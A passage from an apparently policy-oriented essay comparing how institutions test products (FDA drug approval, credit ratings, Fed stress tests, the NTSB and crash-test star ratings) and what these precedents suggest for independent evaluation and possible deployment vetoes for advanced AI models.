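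Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the drugs kept off the market were ineffective. Peltzman therefore compared the benefits that patients lost with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. He found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. He reached the same conclusion when he used experts' opinions of the drugs instead of market data.

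Peltzman's prediction rests on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that fall to market conditions, but he had fitted his equation to those same years, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it would predict later ones. The FDA and others thought that companies were running out of promising research. Thalidomide might also have made companies more cautious whatever the law, and an equation based on earlier years cannot separate that effect from the amendments' effect.

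Peltzman's best reply is a comparison with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971, a relative fall of slightly more than half. A worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries, so the law probably did reduce American introductions considerably. The net cost to patients is much less certain, because it depends on the value of drugs that nobody sold. Peltzman also left the law's effect on drug safety to a separate study, so the 5 to 10 per cent does not account for any injuries the law prevented.

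Drugs that did reach patients took longer and cost more to develop. A separate article from the Cato Institute reports that developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, between 10 and 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development time grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. Critics called this slowdown the "drug lag". Some of the extra time went to the longer trials companies had to run before applying for approval, rather than to the FDA's review.

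Carpenter's emphasis on reputation suggests why officials might delay approving a drug. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that regulators who feel uneasy about a product tend to delay or block it, because they gain esteem by refusing something that might cause harm. The public can identify the victims of a bad drug, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed one rarely know it.

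Congress later tried to shorten reviews without restoring the automatic approvals of 1938. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. If the FDA misses a date, the drug still stays off the market. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, examines a related programme for generic drugs, which are copies of drugs already on the market. After Congress renewed the programme in 2017 and barriers to manufacturing fell, more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. The paper estimates that cheaper copies discouraged some innovation but that consumers gained more than they lost.

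Those gains are weak evidence about how fast the FDA should approve new drugs, because it already knows a great deal about the original drug when it reviews a copy. The paper also finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020, a case closer to the original dispute, had very large net benefits. But a pandemic makes each month of delay unusually harmful, so the same speed might be a mistake for a new sleeping pill.

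The FDA's influence can also decline while the 1962 rule stays in place. According to *Drug Kingpin*, Carpenter thinks the FDA's power over medicines has declined noticeably since a 1997 reform, which he links to a shift to the right in American politics.

### What is peculiar to drugs

The FDA's history suggests that an agency that tests products learns where its legal powers fall short and can have proposals ready when a disaster makes politicians willing to act. Testing alone did not give the FDA control over sales. Its chemists worked for 32 years under a law that let companies sell a drug before anyone had checked it, and Congress had to vote twice to reverse that. Only the review of effectiveness grew gradually inside the agency, in the pattern Koops calls function creep. The FDA is also a single agency that did become a gatekeeper, so its history cannot show how often testing bodies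 do.

Some of the conditions that made approval workable are specific to medicines. A drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, and the 1962 law required manufacturing controls to keep each product at its stated strength and purity. A trial result from 1965 can therefore apply to a pill sold in 1975. The FDA also judges a drug for the uses and doses stated on its label, which limits what the company has to prove.

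Researchers can also measure a drug's effects with controlled trials, which compare patients who take it with similar patients who do not. Without that comparison, they might credit a drug for recoveries that would have happened anyway. Congress could require "well-controlled investigations" in 1962 because medical researchers already knew how to run them. In the 1930s, Cavers had doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of a comprehensive licensing system.

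*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites *An FDA for AI* by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for the most advanced AI models. It recommends several measures to pursue before imposing that requirement. The United States introduced drug approval gradually. In 1906 Congress gave federal chemists the job of examining medicines, but companies did not have to prove that a new medicine was safe until 1938, or that it worked until 1962.

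## Credit ratings and bank stress tests: measurements written into financial rules

Congress gave the FDA control over new drugs by passing laws in 1938 and 1962. Credit rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay, gained power over the bond market with much less debate. Starting in 1931, regulators wrote the agencies' ratings into one rule after another. Bank stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve, which already supervised the biggest American banks, led the first test in an emergency in 2009 and later used annual tests to limit what banks could pay their shareholders.

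### How regulators turned ratings into rules

John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings to investors in a printed manual. An investor who disagreed with a rating could ignore it. On today's best-known scale, ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Bonds rated BBB- or above are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or "junk".

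In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that they could record bonds rated BBB or better at the price they had paid. They had to mark lower-rated bonds down to the market price and charge half the loss to their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1936 the Comptroller banned banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" to identify such bonds.

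In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a list of approved rating agencies for its net capital rule. The rule makes brokers deduct a percentage from the value of the securities they hold, as a cushion against falling prices. The SEC allowed a smaller deduction for bonds with good ratings, so it had to prevent anyone from setting up an agency and giving bonds high ratings they didn't deserve. It therefore accepted ratings only from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". It published no clear criteria for recognition, and the requirement became a barrier to new agencies, as the economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking Committee in 2009. At the end of 2000 only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were recognized.

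| Year | Rule-maker | What a bond's rating affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Comptroller of the Currency | Whether a bank could record it at cost |
| 1936 | Comptroller of the Currency | Whether a bank could buy it |
| 1951 | State insurance regulators | How much capital an insurer needed to hold against it |
| 1975 | SEC | How much a broker had to deduct from its value |
| 1989 | Congress | Whether a savings and loan association could invest in it |
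| 1991 | SEC | How much of it a money market fund could hold |
| 2001 | Federal bank regulators | How much capital a bank needed if the bond was backed by loans |

The 2001 rule made a good rating worth a calculable amount of money. Banks had to hold capital according to this formula:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

Ordinary home mortgages had a risk weight of 50 per cent, so a bank with $100 million of them needed $4 million of capital. Securities backed by such mortgages and rated AAA or AA had a weight of 20 per cent, so $100 million of them needed $1.6 million. Some reduction made sense, because holders of lower-rated securities from the same mortgage pool took the first losses. But whether a security qualified for the lower weight depended on a private firm's opinion. In 2004 Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, also let countries base the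 weights for ordinary company loans on ratings.

### Partnoy's regulatory licence

Until then, the usual explanation for the agencies' success was that investors would stop using an agency that was often wrong, so it had to protect its reputation by being careful. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, disputed this. If a rule lets banks buy only bonds with good ratings, a company that wants to borrow from banks needs a good rating, and only a recognised agency can provide one. The company will pay for the rating even if investors learn nothing from it. Partnoy, a law professor, said the company is buying a "regulatory licence". An agency that sells these licences can be wrong often without losing its customers.

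Partnoy argued that credit ratings usually followed bond prices instead of predicting them, yet the agencies had prospered since the 1970s, when regulators began citing ratings more widely. Enron later became the standard example, because the major agencies rated the energy company investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. According to Varma's *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, Partnoy found in a later paper that Moody's finances were too different from those of financial publishers for the firms to be selling the same thing.

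High profits alone are weak evidence, since any business with few competitors may earn them. A better test came in 2003, when the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion. Dominion had already published ratings of many American companies, so recognition gave investors no new information about them. But its ratings now counted under the rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that companies with better ratings from Dominion than from the other agencies could then borrow more cheaply. Each step by which Dominion's rating was higher lowered the interest rate by about 0.39 percentage points, which saves $3.9 million a year on $1 billion of debt. The effect was larger near the investment-grade boundary, as Partnoy's theory predicts.

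Another natural experiment counts against the extreme form of the theory. In 1982 Moody's divided most of its rating categories into finer steps without warning. No borrower had become more or less risky, and no bond had crossed the investment-grade boundary. Kliger and Sarig (2000) found that bond prices still moved in the direction of the new steps, so investors were learning something from the ratings. The timing is also a problem for Partnoy, since rating remained a small business for decades after the 1936 rule. He can reply that defaults were rare in those decades and that most of the rules came later. The evidence suggests that agencies sold both information and legal privileges, and that the privileges were worth most at the rating thresholds set by rules.

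### The mortgage securities that lost their AAA ratings

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. A Senate investigation looked at securities from 2006 and 2007 backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. It found that agencies had cut more than 90 per cent of the AAA ratings on these securities to junk.

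The agencies' models had underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. The issuers also chose and paid the agencies, the same arrangement that gave auditors in Gujarat a reason to report what their clients wanted. Banks combined the lower-rated slices of many mortgage pools into new securities called CDOs and obtained AAA ratings for most of the result. Partnoy thought these securities existed only to exploit the agencies' mistakes. Varma expected competition to produce better models and end the practice, but the CDO market collapsed first.

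Downgrades make the ratings look worse than the eventual losses do. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that AAA-rated American mortgage securities without a government guarantee had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. That figure excludes CDOs, many of which did far worse. A bank that had to sell in 2008 had to accept that year's low prices, whatever the mortgages eventually paid. Because so many rules used ratings, each downgrade also raised the capital requirements of many holders at once.

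In a 2009 statement to the SEC, Partnoy described overdependence on ratings as the underlying disease and the agencies' poor work and conflicts of interest as symptoms. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013) suggests one way the two could be linked, which is that agencies with a privileged position did not have to compete on quality and so may have stayed at a minimal level of competence. Rules that relied on ratings can't explain all the demand for AAA securities, however, since lightly regulated investors bought them too.

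### What section 939A removed

Congress tried to end the dependence in July 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. The section required every federal agency to review its rules on creditworthiness within a year, then remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute a standard of its own.

A separate section of the Act exposed rating agencies to lawsuits if a prospectus included their ratings with their consent, so they refused consent. But SEC rules required the prospectuses of many asset-backed securities to disclose ratings. New issues stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement the day after President Obama signed the Act.

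Finding replacements took much longer than a year. In 2012 the Comptroller redefined an investment-grade bond as one whose issuer can adequately meet its commitments. Banks must judge this for themselves, though they may still consult ratings. The SEC changed its net capital rule at the end of 2013 and its money market rule in 2015, but did not remove ratings from a rule on trading during share and bond offerings until 2023.

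Bank capital rules can lose the distinction between safe and risky loans when regulators stop using credit ratings. The 2013 rules gave nearly all company loans the same risk weight, so a bank needs as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a risky one. For mortgage securities, the regulators wrote a formula based on missed payments and on how much loss other investors would absorb first.

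Section 939A did not bind state insurance regulators, who still use ratings for most corporate bonds. They had already replaced ratings for mortgage securities with estimates of expected losses from outside modelling firms. Becker and Opp (2013) calculated that insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for their structured securities in 2012, but would have needed $19.4 billion if the ratings had stayed in place. The change therefore left insurers with less protection against unexpected losses.

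Ratings also survive in foreign bank rules, pension funds' investment policies and the definitions of widely used bond indexes. The Federal Reserve returned to them in 2020, when its emergency programme to buy company bonds generally required issuers to have had an investment-grade rating just before the programme began. This was a condition for bond purchases rather than a bank regulation, but it used much the same cutoff as the Comptroller had in 1936.

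Federal rules therefore rely on ratings much less than they did, but market participants rely on them only modestly less. The three largest agencies still produce more than 90% of the ratings that the SEC counts. If their ratings had been valuable only for satisfying federal rules, section 939A should have ruined them. We cannot tell from their survival how much of their remaining business comes from useful information, how much from state and foreign rules, and how much from habit.

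But Congress also tightened regulation of the agencies themselves. Peirce (2014), in *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies*, complained that new SEC rules continued the government's "shaping and molding" of the industry. Closer supervision may improve ratings, but it may also reassure investors that government-approved agencies deserve their trust.

### The emergency test of 2009

Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, writes in *Taking the Stress Out of Stress Testing* (2019) that the financial crisis cost the United States trillions of dollars in lost output. By early 2009 investors could not tell which banks were sound, so they assumed the worst about all of them. Three federal agencies examined the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said in his *Statement regarding the Supervisory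 Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that these companies held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system and that more than 150 specialists took part in the examination.

The supervisors imagined a recession worse than forecasters expected. The economy would shrink by 3.3 per cent in 2009 and barely grow in 2010, when unemployment would average 10.3 per cent. House prices would fall by 22 per cent in 2009 and another 7 per cent in 2010. Each bank estimated its losses and income under these conditions, and supervisors checked the estimates against their own benchmarks. A bank passed if, at the end of 2010, its common shareholders' capital would still equal at least 4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and a broader measure of its capital would equal at least 6 per cent.

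The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the 19 banks' potential losses at about $600 billion. Ten of them needed $185 billion more capital than they held at the end of 2008. They had already covered $110 billion of this, mainly by selling assets, exchanging other kinds of shares for common shares and earning more than expected in early 2009, which left about $75 billion to raise. Of that, Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion.

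The ten banks had six months to raise the money. If private investors refused, a bank could take capital from the Treasury on fairly unattractive terms. Nine needed no new government money, and the tenth, GMAC, received public funds from the rescue of the car industry. The Dallas Fed (2009) reported that by November the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity.

Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury during the test and later became a governor of the Federal Reserve, calls it remarkably successful in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, but gives much of the credit to the government's backing. Taxpayers already had stakes in all but one of the 19 banks. Without that backing, supervisors would have announced that ten huge banks were short of capital with no assurance that anyone would supply it, and they might have started the panic they wanted to stop.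 Supervisors could publish bad results because a bank that failed the test could stay open.

### From a one-time test to control over dividends

When the Federal Reserve published the results, it said that the extra capital "does not represent a new capital standard". Fourteen months later, Congress required annual stress tests in the Dodd-Frank Act. *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (Tarullo, 2024) explains that the Act required a published summary but did not specify what should happen to a bank that did badly.

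The Federal Reserve settled that question with a regulation in 2011. Large banks had to submit their plans for dividends and share buybacks, which reduce capital because the money leaves the bank. If the test projected that a bank would fall below any minimum requirement after making these payments, the Board would normally object, and the bank had to submit a smaller plan.

The Board could also object because of how a bank managed its risks. In 2014 Citigroup stayed above every minimum in the test, but the Board found its planning too weak and blocked a proposed $6.4 billion share buyback. Deutsche Bank's American business failed on similar grounds in 2015, 2016 and 2018.

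Banks complained that such objections were subjective. From 2017 the Federal Reserve exempted smaller and simpler banks from them, and in 2019 it began phasing them out for the rest. Since then, examiners have reviewed banks' planning through ordinary supervision. Supervisors may still act against a bank with weak planning, but the Federal Reserve no longer publicly vetoes its dividends for that reason.

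In 2020 the Board replaced its quantitative objections with a formula:

stress capital buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the test + one year of planned dividends

The buffer must be at least 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 to 8.5 per cent in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent, the 3.5-point fall and the dividends give it a buffer of 4 per cent. This is added to a basic requirement of 4.5 per cent and, for the largest banks, a surcharge. The bank may pay out any amount while its capital stays above the total, but automatic limits apply if it falls below. If the ratio falls by 4.5 points in the next test instead of 3.5, a bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another $4 billion of capital. The Board no longer has to vote on the bank's plan, so the assumptions of the Board's modellers directly affect what shareholders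 receive.

| Period | What the result affected | How the decision was made |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | How much capital the bank had to raise | Supervisors compared projected capital with a temporary standard |
| 2011–20 | Whether the bank could make its planned payments | The Board could object on the numbers or, for many banks, on its judgement of their planning |
| From 2020 | The size of the bank's capital buffer | A formula used the test results |
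| 2026 | Nothing immediate | The Board kept the old buffers |

### The dispute over an open test

Tarullo argues that this link to capital has made the test predictable, because banks lobby for stable requirements and an agency finds it easier to repeat a procedure than to redesign it every year. He notes that the Federal Reserve hesitated to use a special stress test at the start of the Covid-19 crisis, although the success of such a test in an earlier crisis had inspired the whole system. The Financial Services Forum's *Pairing words with analysis*, a reply from a group representing the largest banks, finds that the tests' inputs and results have not become less varied. It also maintains that the 2020 buffer increased capital requirements for the Forum's members. That answers people who think the buffer favored big banks, but a high requirement can still respond slowly to new risks.

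In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve to make it publish its stress-test models and scenarios in draft and invite comments, as agencies normally do with regulations. Their argument had merit, because a change in an unpublished model could cost a bank billions of dollars. The Federal Reserve already published descriptions of its methods, but not enough for a bank to reproduce its own result.

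The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) set out the Board's plan to open the process to public comment. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned of an "ossified exercise" that banks could learn to game. He had also predicted that banks would object to assumptions that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that lowered them, so that public comment would gradually weaken the test. He pointed to an earlier test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks before 2008.

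In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep existing buffers until 2027, when its models would take account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because the buffers would not reflect the banks' latest risks. For that year the test went back to providing information. A poor result would not have changed a bank's buffer, although supervisors could have acted in other ways. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks would stay above their minimum requirement despite more than $708 billion of loan losses.

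The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and on important model changes. From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of two years' results. In the example above, the bank's requirement would rise by $2 billion in the first year instead of $4 billion. The Federal Reserve expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing total capital (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, thinks they will significantly weaken the test. The first test under the new rules will be in 2027, so nobody can yet compare these predictions with results. The trade associations dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill 2026, *Bank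 Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

Tarullo and Barr would both have preferred to separate the test from capital requirements, though Tarullo with some reluctance. The Board would raise ordinary requirements to make up the difference and use the test to learn about risks. It could then change scenarios freely, and Barr argues that it would have no legal reason to publish its models for comment. However, requirements would fit each bank less closely, and senior bankers would probably give the test less attention. Both men helped to run the system and want to protect it, but their proposal would remove its most direct power, which is to set capital requirements.

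### Why neither route was easy to reverse

No single regulator was responsible for all the rules that used credit ratings. Each could treat the others' reliance as a sign that ratings were good enough, and none could end the dependence alone. Reversing it took an act of Congress, followed by years of separate rule-making and a search for substitutes. This history fits Koops's idea of function creep fairly well until the 1980s, when Congress itself began adding references to ratings.

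The Federal Reserve had more control over the stress test because it ran the models and wrote the rules that used them. It could abandon its objections to dividend plans, freeze the buffers and reopen the models by majority vote, although only Congress can end the annual tests. Cutting the link between the tests and capital requirements would still be difficult, because requirements would fall unless the Board raised them elsewhere, and banks would contest the increase. The 2009 test resembles Higgs's ratchet, since an emergency measure led to a permanent programme. But officials have since given up some of the discretion they gained, under pressure from the banks they supervise.

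Private AI auditors could follow the rating agencies' path if insurers, government buyers and legislators all relied on the same few reports. Under California's SB 813, as introduced, a developer might have bought a certificate mainly for the legal protection, as Partnoy thinks companies buy ratings. Insurers and courts could also keep using a discredited certificate after the legislature repealed the law that made it valuable.

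Government tests with binding results are closer to the Federal Reserve's stress tests. The European AI Office is part of the Commission, so one institution could correct both the test and its consequences. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, much of the testing behind the NSA's recommendations would probably stay secret, so developers would have the same reason as the banks to demand the details. They might have less success in court, because American law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual requirement to invite public comment on new rules.

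## Institutions that investigate without deciding, and the case for a veto

The Federal Reserve runs the bank stress test and also writes the rules that attach consequences to the results. In American aviation, Congress divided those jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and makes the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. Both sides of the argument over AI evaluators can cite the NTSB's record. Recipients have carried out most of its recommendations, but the FAA has not acted on one from 2008, and 67 people died in 2025 in a collision that following it might have prevented.

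### How Congress took investigation away from the regulator

The Commerce Department began investigating air crashes in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines, took over in 1940. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as an independent agency inside the new Transportation Department, which also includes the FAA. The board's funding still came through the department, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1974 Congress moved the board out of the department entirely. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that Congress thought no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The Transportation Department regulates much of the transport system, so honest investigators may have to blame it for an accident.

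In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board mainly blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, but it also named the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audits as a contributing cause. If the FAA had run the investigation, its staff would have been judging their own inspections.

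The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. The fixed terms give members only limited protection. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

Investigators do not need an airline's permission to look at its records or wreckage. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code lets them "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". They rely on engineers from the companies involved, who know the equipment best and take part as formal "parties", but the board writes the conclusions itself.

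Lawyers cannot use a board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The ban covers the board's own findings, including the probable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) treats the investigators' factual report as a separate document, and courts have generally allowed lawyers to use it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. An engineer who admits a mistake to investigators therefore knows that no jury will hear the board's conclusions, although the facts may still be used in court.

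The board makes binding decisions only when it hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked. In these cases it reviews the FAA's decisions and does not enforce its own recommendations.

When the NTSB sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses, and the board publishes the whole exchange. The Secretary may still refuse every recommendation. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the board tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." But a refusal stays on the public record and can be cited after the next crash. No American law requires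 an AI developer, or the Commerce Department, to answer a finding from CAISI in this way.

### How often recipients act

The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed over 13,000 of them. By its own count, recipients carried out 82 per cent of the closed recommendations. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable.

These figures leave out recommendations that are still open, and a reluctant agency can keep one open for years. At the end of 2025, the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had given responses the board considered unacceptable to 197 open recommendations. The FAA accounted for 60, the road safety agency for 62 and the railway regulator for 38.

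Journalists' counts are also less favorable. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that since 2000 nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) put the railway regulator's record at five out of 81.

The 82 per cent also includes alternatives that the board accepted in place of its own proposals, and some recipients would have made the change anyway. But it excludes changes that companies and agencies make before the board recommends anything. The NTSB recorded 356 of these in 2025. Boston's transit authority, for example, began installing cameras on its streetcars after investigators could not establish why an operator had passed a red signal and derailed.

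### The cockpit warning that the FAA has not required

Aircraft in busy American airspace must carry equipment called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. They do not have to carry the receiver, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them and can sound an alert. The NTSB urged the FAA to adopt the receiver in 2008 and again after a 2019 collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

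On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing everyone on board both aircraft. According to the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), the jet's pilots had 19.5 seconds' warning and would have had 59 with an ADS-B In receiver. The helicopter's crew had no alert but could have had one 48 seconds before impact. She told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried the receiver. She is very likely right, though a simulation can show when an alert would have come more reliably than how the pilots would have responded.

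The board had a similar experience earlier with collision avoidance systems. It first asked the FAA to require one in 1969, and getting them into airliners took two decades and an act of Congress.

The board made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* reports that the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The FAA had reviewed some helicopter routes and issued a directive on keeping helicopters and planes apart, but it had not told the board whether it would require ADS-B In receivers. By contrast, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately on the board's urgent March 2025 recommendations about the helicopter route near the runway. Restricting one route is cheaper and quicker than requiring receivers on thousands of aircraft.

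Cost has also slowed Congress. The Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring the receivers in December 2025, but in February 2026 the bill failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House. House opponents argued that the equipment would cost airlines too much, according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*. On 17 November 2026, leaders from both chambers announced an agreement to require the receivers on civilian aircraft, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, one of which was involved in the collision.

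The FAA has to weigh the cost of a rule against its benefits, but the board can recommend one without doing so. The board can therefore say plainly what would make flying safer and leave someone else to decide whether it is worth the cost. In this case the FAA took so long to decide that the arrangement looks like a failure. But if the board could issue orders, airlines would dispute its cost estimates during every investigation, and the board would have a reason to leave out recommendations it could not defend in court.

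Homendy told senators that she would support turning the recommendations into legal requirements, which she said Congress could do "simply by requiring the entities to adopt the recommendations" (Roll Call, *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, 2026). She was asking Congress to decide and did not seek rule-making power for the board. However, if Congress routinely adopted such reports, companies would start to treat each draft recommendation as a draft law.

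### Crash-test stars and compulsory standards

Publishing test results can change products even if no regulator acts on them. In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles an hour and publishing the results. The compulsory standard at the time used 30 miles an hour. Because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, the faster test involves about 36 per cent more energy:

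(35 / 30)² ≈ 1.36

Since the 1990s NHTSA has summarised the results as one to five stars, and since 2007 manufacturers have had to print the stars on the price sticker of each new car.

NHTSA also writes the compulsory standards. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet them, and NHTSA can force a recall if they do not. It does not approve cars before sale, so it has only stop power even over compliance with these standards. A car with one star is legal if it meets the standards, and buyers decide whether one star is too few.

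The stars do reflect differences in the risk of dying in a real crash. In 1994 Charles Kahane and colleagues at NHTSA studied head-on collisions on American roads. When a car with a good score hit a car of similar weight with a poor one, the driver of the better-scoring car was about 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die. Comparing two drivers in the same collision removes most of the distortion that would arise if careful people bought safer cars.

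The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2005 that the ratings had encouraged manufacturers to build safer vehicles. By then so many vehicles scored well that the ratings barely helped buyers choose between them, and NHTSA introduced harder tests for 2011 models. Air bags became compulsory in the same period, so the ratings don't explain all of the improvement. It is also hard to separate the effect of buyers' choices from that of manufacturers' fear of bad publicity.

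The compulsory standards cover technology with a much larger measured effect. Kahane later estimated that seat belts, air bags and other equipment associated with the standards saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. This figure includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before they had to, so it overstates what compulsion alone achieved.

The two systems have also influenced each other. When NHTSA revised its air bag standard, it raised the speed of one compulsory test to 35 miles an hour, the speed the ratings had long used. It gave public notice of the new rule and phased it in from 2007, whereas with bonds, people discovered only afterwards that ratings had become a legal requirement.

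Star ratings work partly because car buyers are choosing protection for themselves and their families. For most of its history, the programme rated only how well a car protected its occupants, not pedestrians. A company that buys an AI model similarly cares whether the model will delete the company's files. It cares much less whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a hospital, so published scores would put less pressure on developers to prevent attacks on third parties than to prevent harm to customers.

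### What keeps testers apart from the decision

Several arrangements kept the NTSB and the star ratings separate from the power to approve products, and AI evaluators mostly lack them. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes, and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data or models were at most partly independent. The sample is small and comes from published documents, but the explanation is plausible. Researchers who depend on a company's resources may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

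| | NTSB | Crash-test stars | UK AISI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set by statute: find causes and recommend changes | Set by statute: inform buyers | Set by ministers: study advanced AI and ways to reduce its risks | Set by agreement: assess Anthropic's risks |
| Money | Its own funds from Congress | Part of NHTSA's budget | Government budget | Donations |
| Access | Legal right to inspect | NHTSA buys cars from dealers | Voluntary agreements | An agreement that Anthropic can end |
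| Publication | The law requires it to publish recommendations and the department's replies | Stars appear on the price sticker | Can publish, but has no right to see a model first | Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Who acts on findings | Regulators, companies and Congress | Buyers | Developers and ministers | Anthropic |

NHTSA has the simplest form of secured access, because a manufacturer can hardly stop the government from buying a car that dealers sell to everyone. An AI evaluator can also buy access to a released model, but the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change it between tests. Before release, the evaluator can't buy access, so it needs either the developer's consent or a legal right to access.

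The last row of the table shows that the NTSB and METR also differ in who receives their findings. The NTSB sends recommendations to manufacturers such as Boeing and to the FAA, which can make rules that manufacturers must follow. METR's most important reader is the company whose models it examines. METR does not decide whether a model is released, but its findings don't go to any independent body that does.

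### The case for a veto

Supporters of a veto argue that companies can easily ignore a warning that has no consequences, especially once they have announced a launch date. Gottheimer, who sponsored the bill for compulsory NSA reviews, said on 17 November that it was very important "to make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reported. The history of ADS-B In supports him. Almost 17 years passed between the board's 2008 recommendation and the Washington collision, even though the FAA had to answer the board in writing and the board could publish whatever it wanted. AI evaluators also have less time. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on launch day, too late to persuade anyone to wait.

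Accident investigators also can learn only from accidents that have already happened. The NTSB has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967, most involving small aircraft, and a lesson from one crash can prevent many others. Recommendations would suit AI if its accidents were frequent and limited, like the break-in at Hugging Face, but they would come too late if the first serious accident were a pandemic that someone had started with a model's help. People who expect an accident like that have a good reason to want a veto, even if most reviews find nothing.

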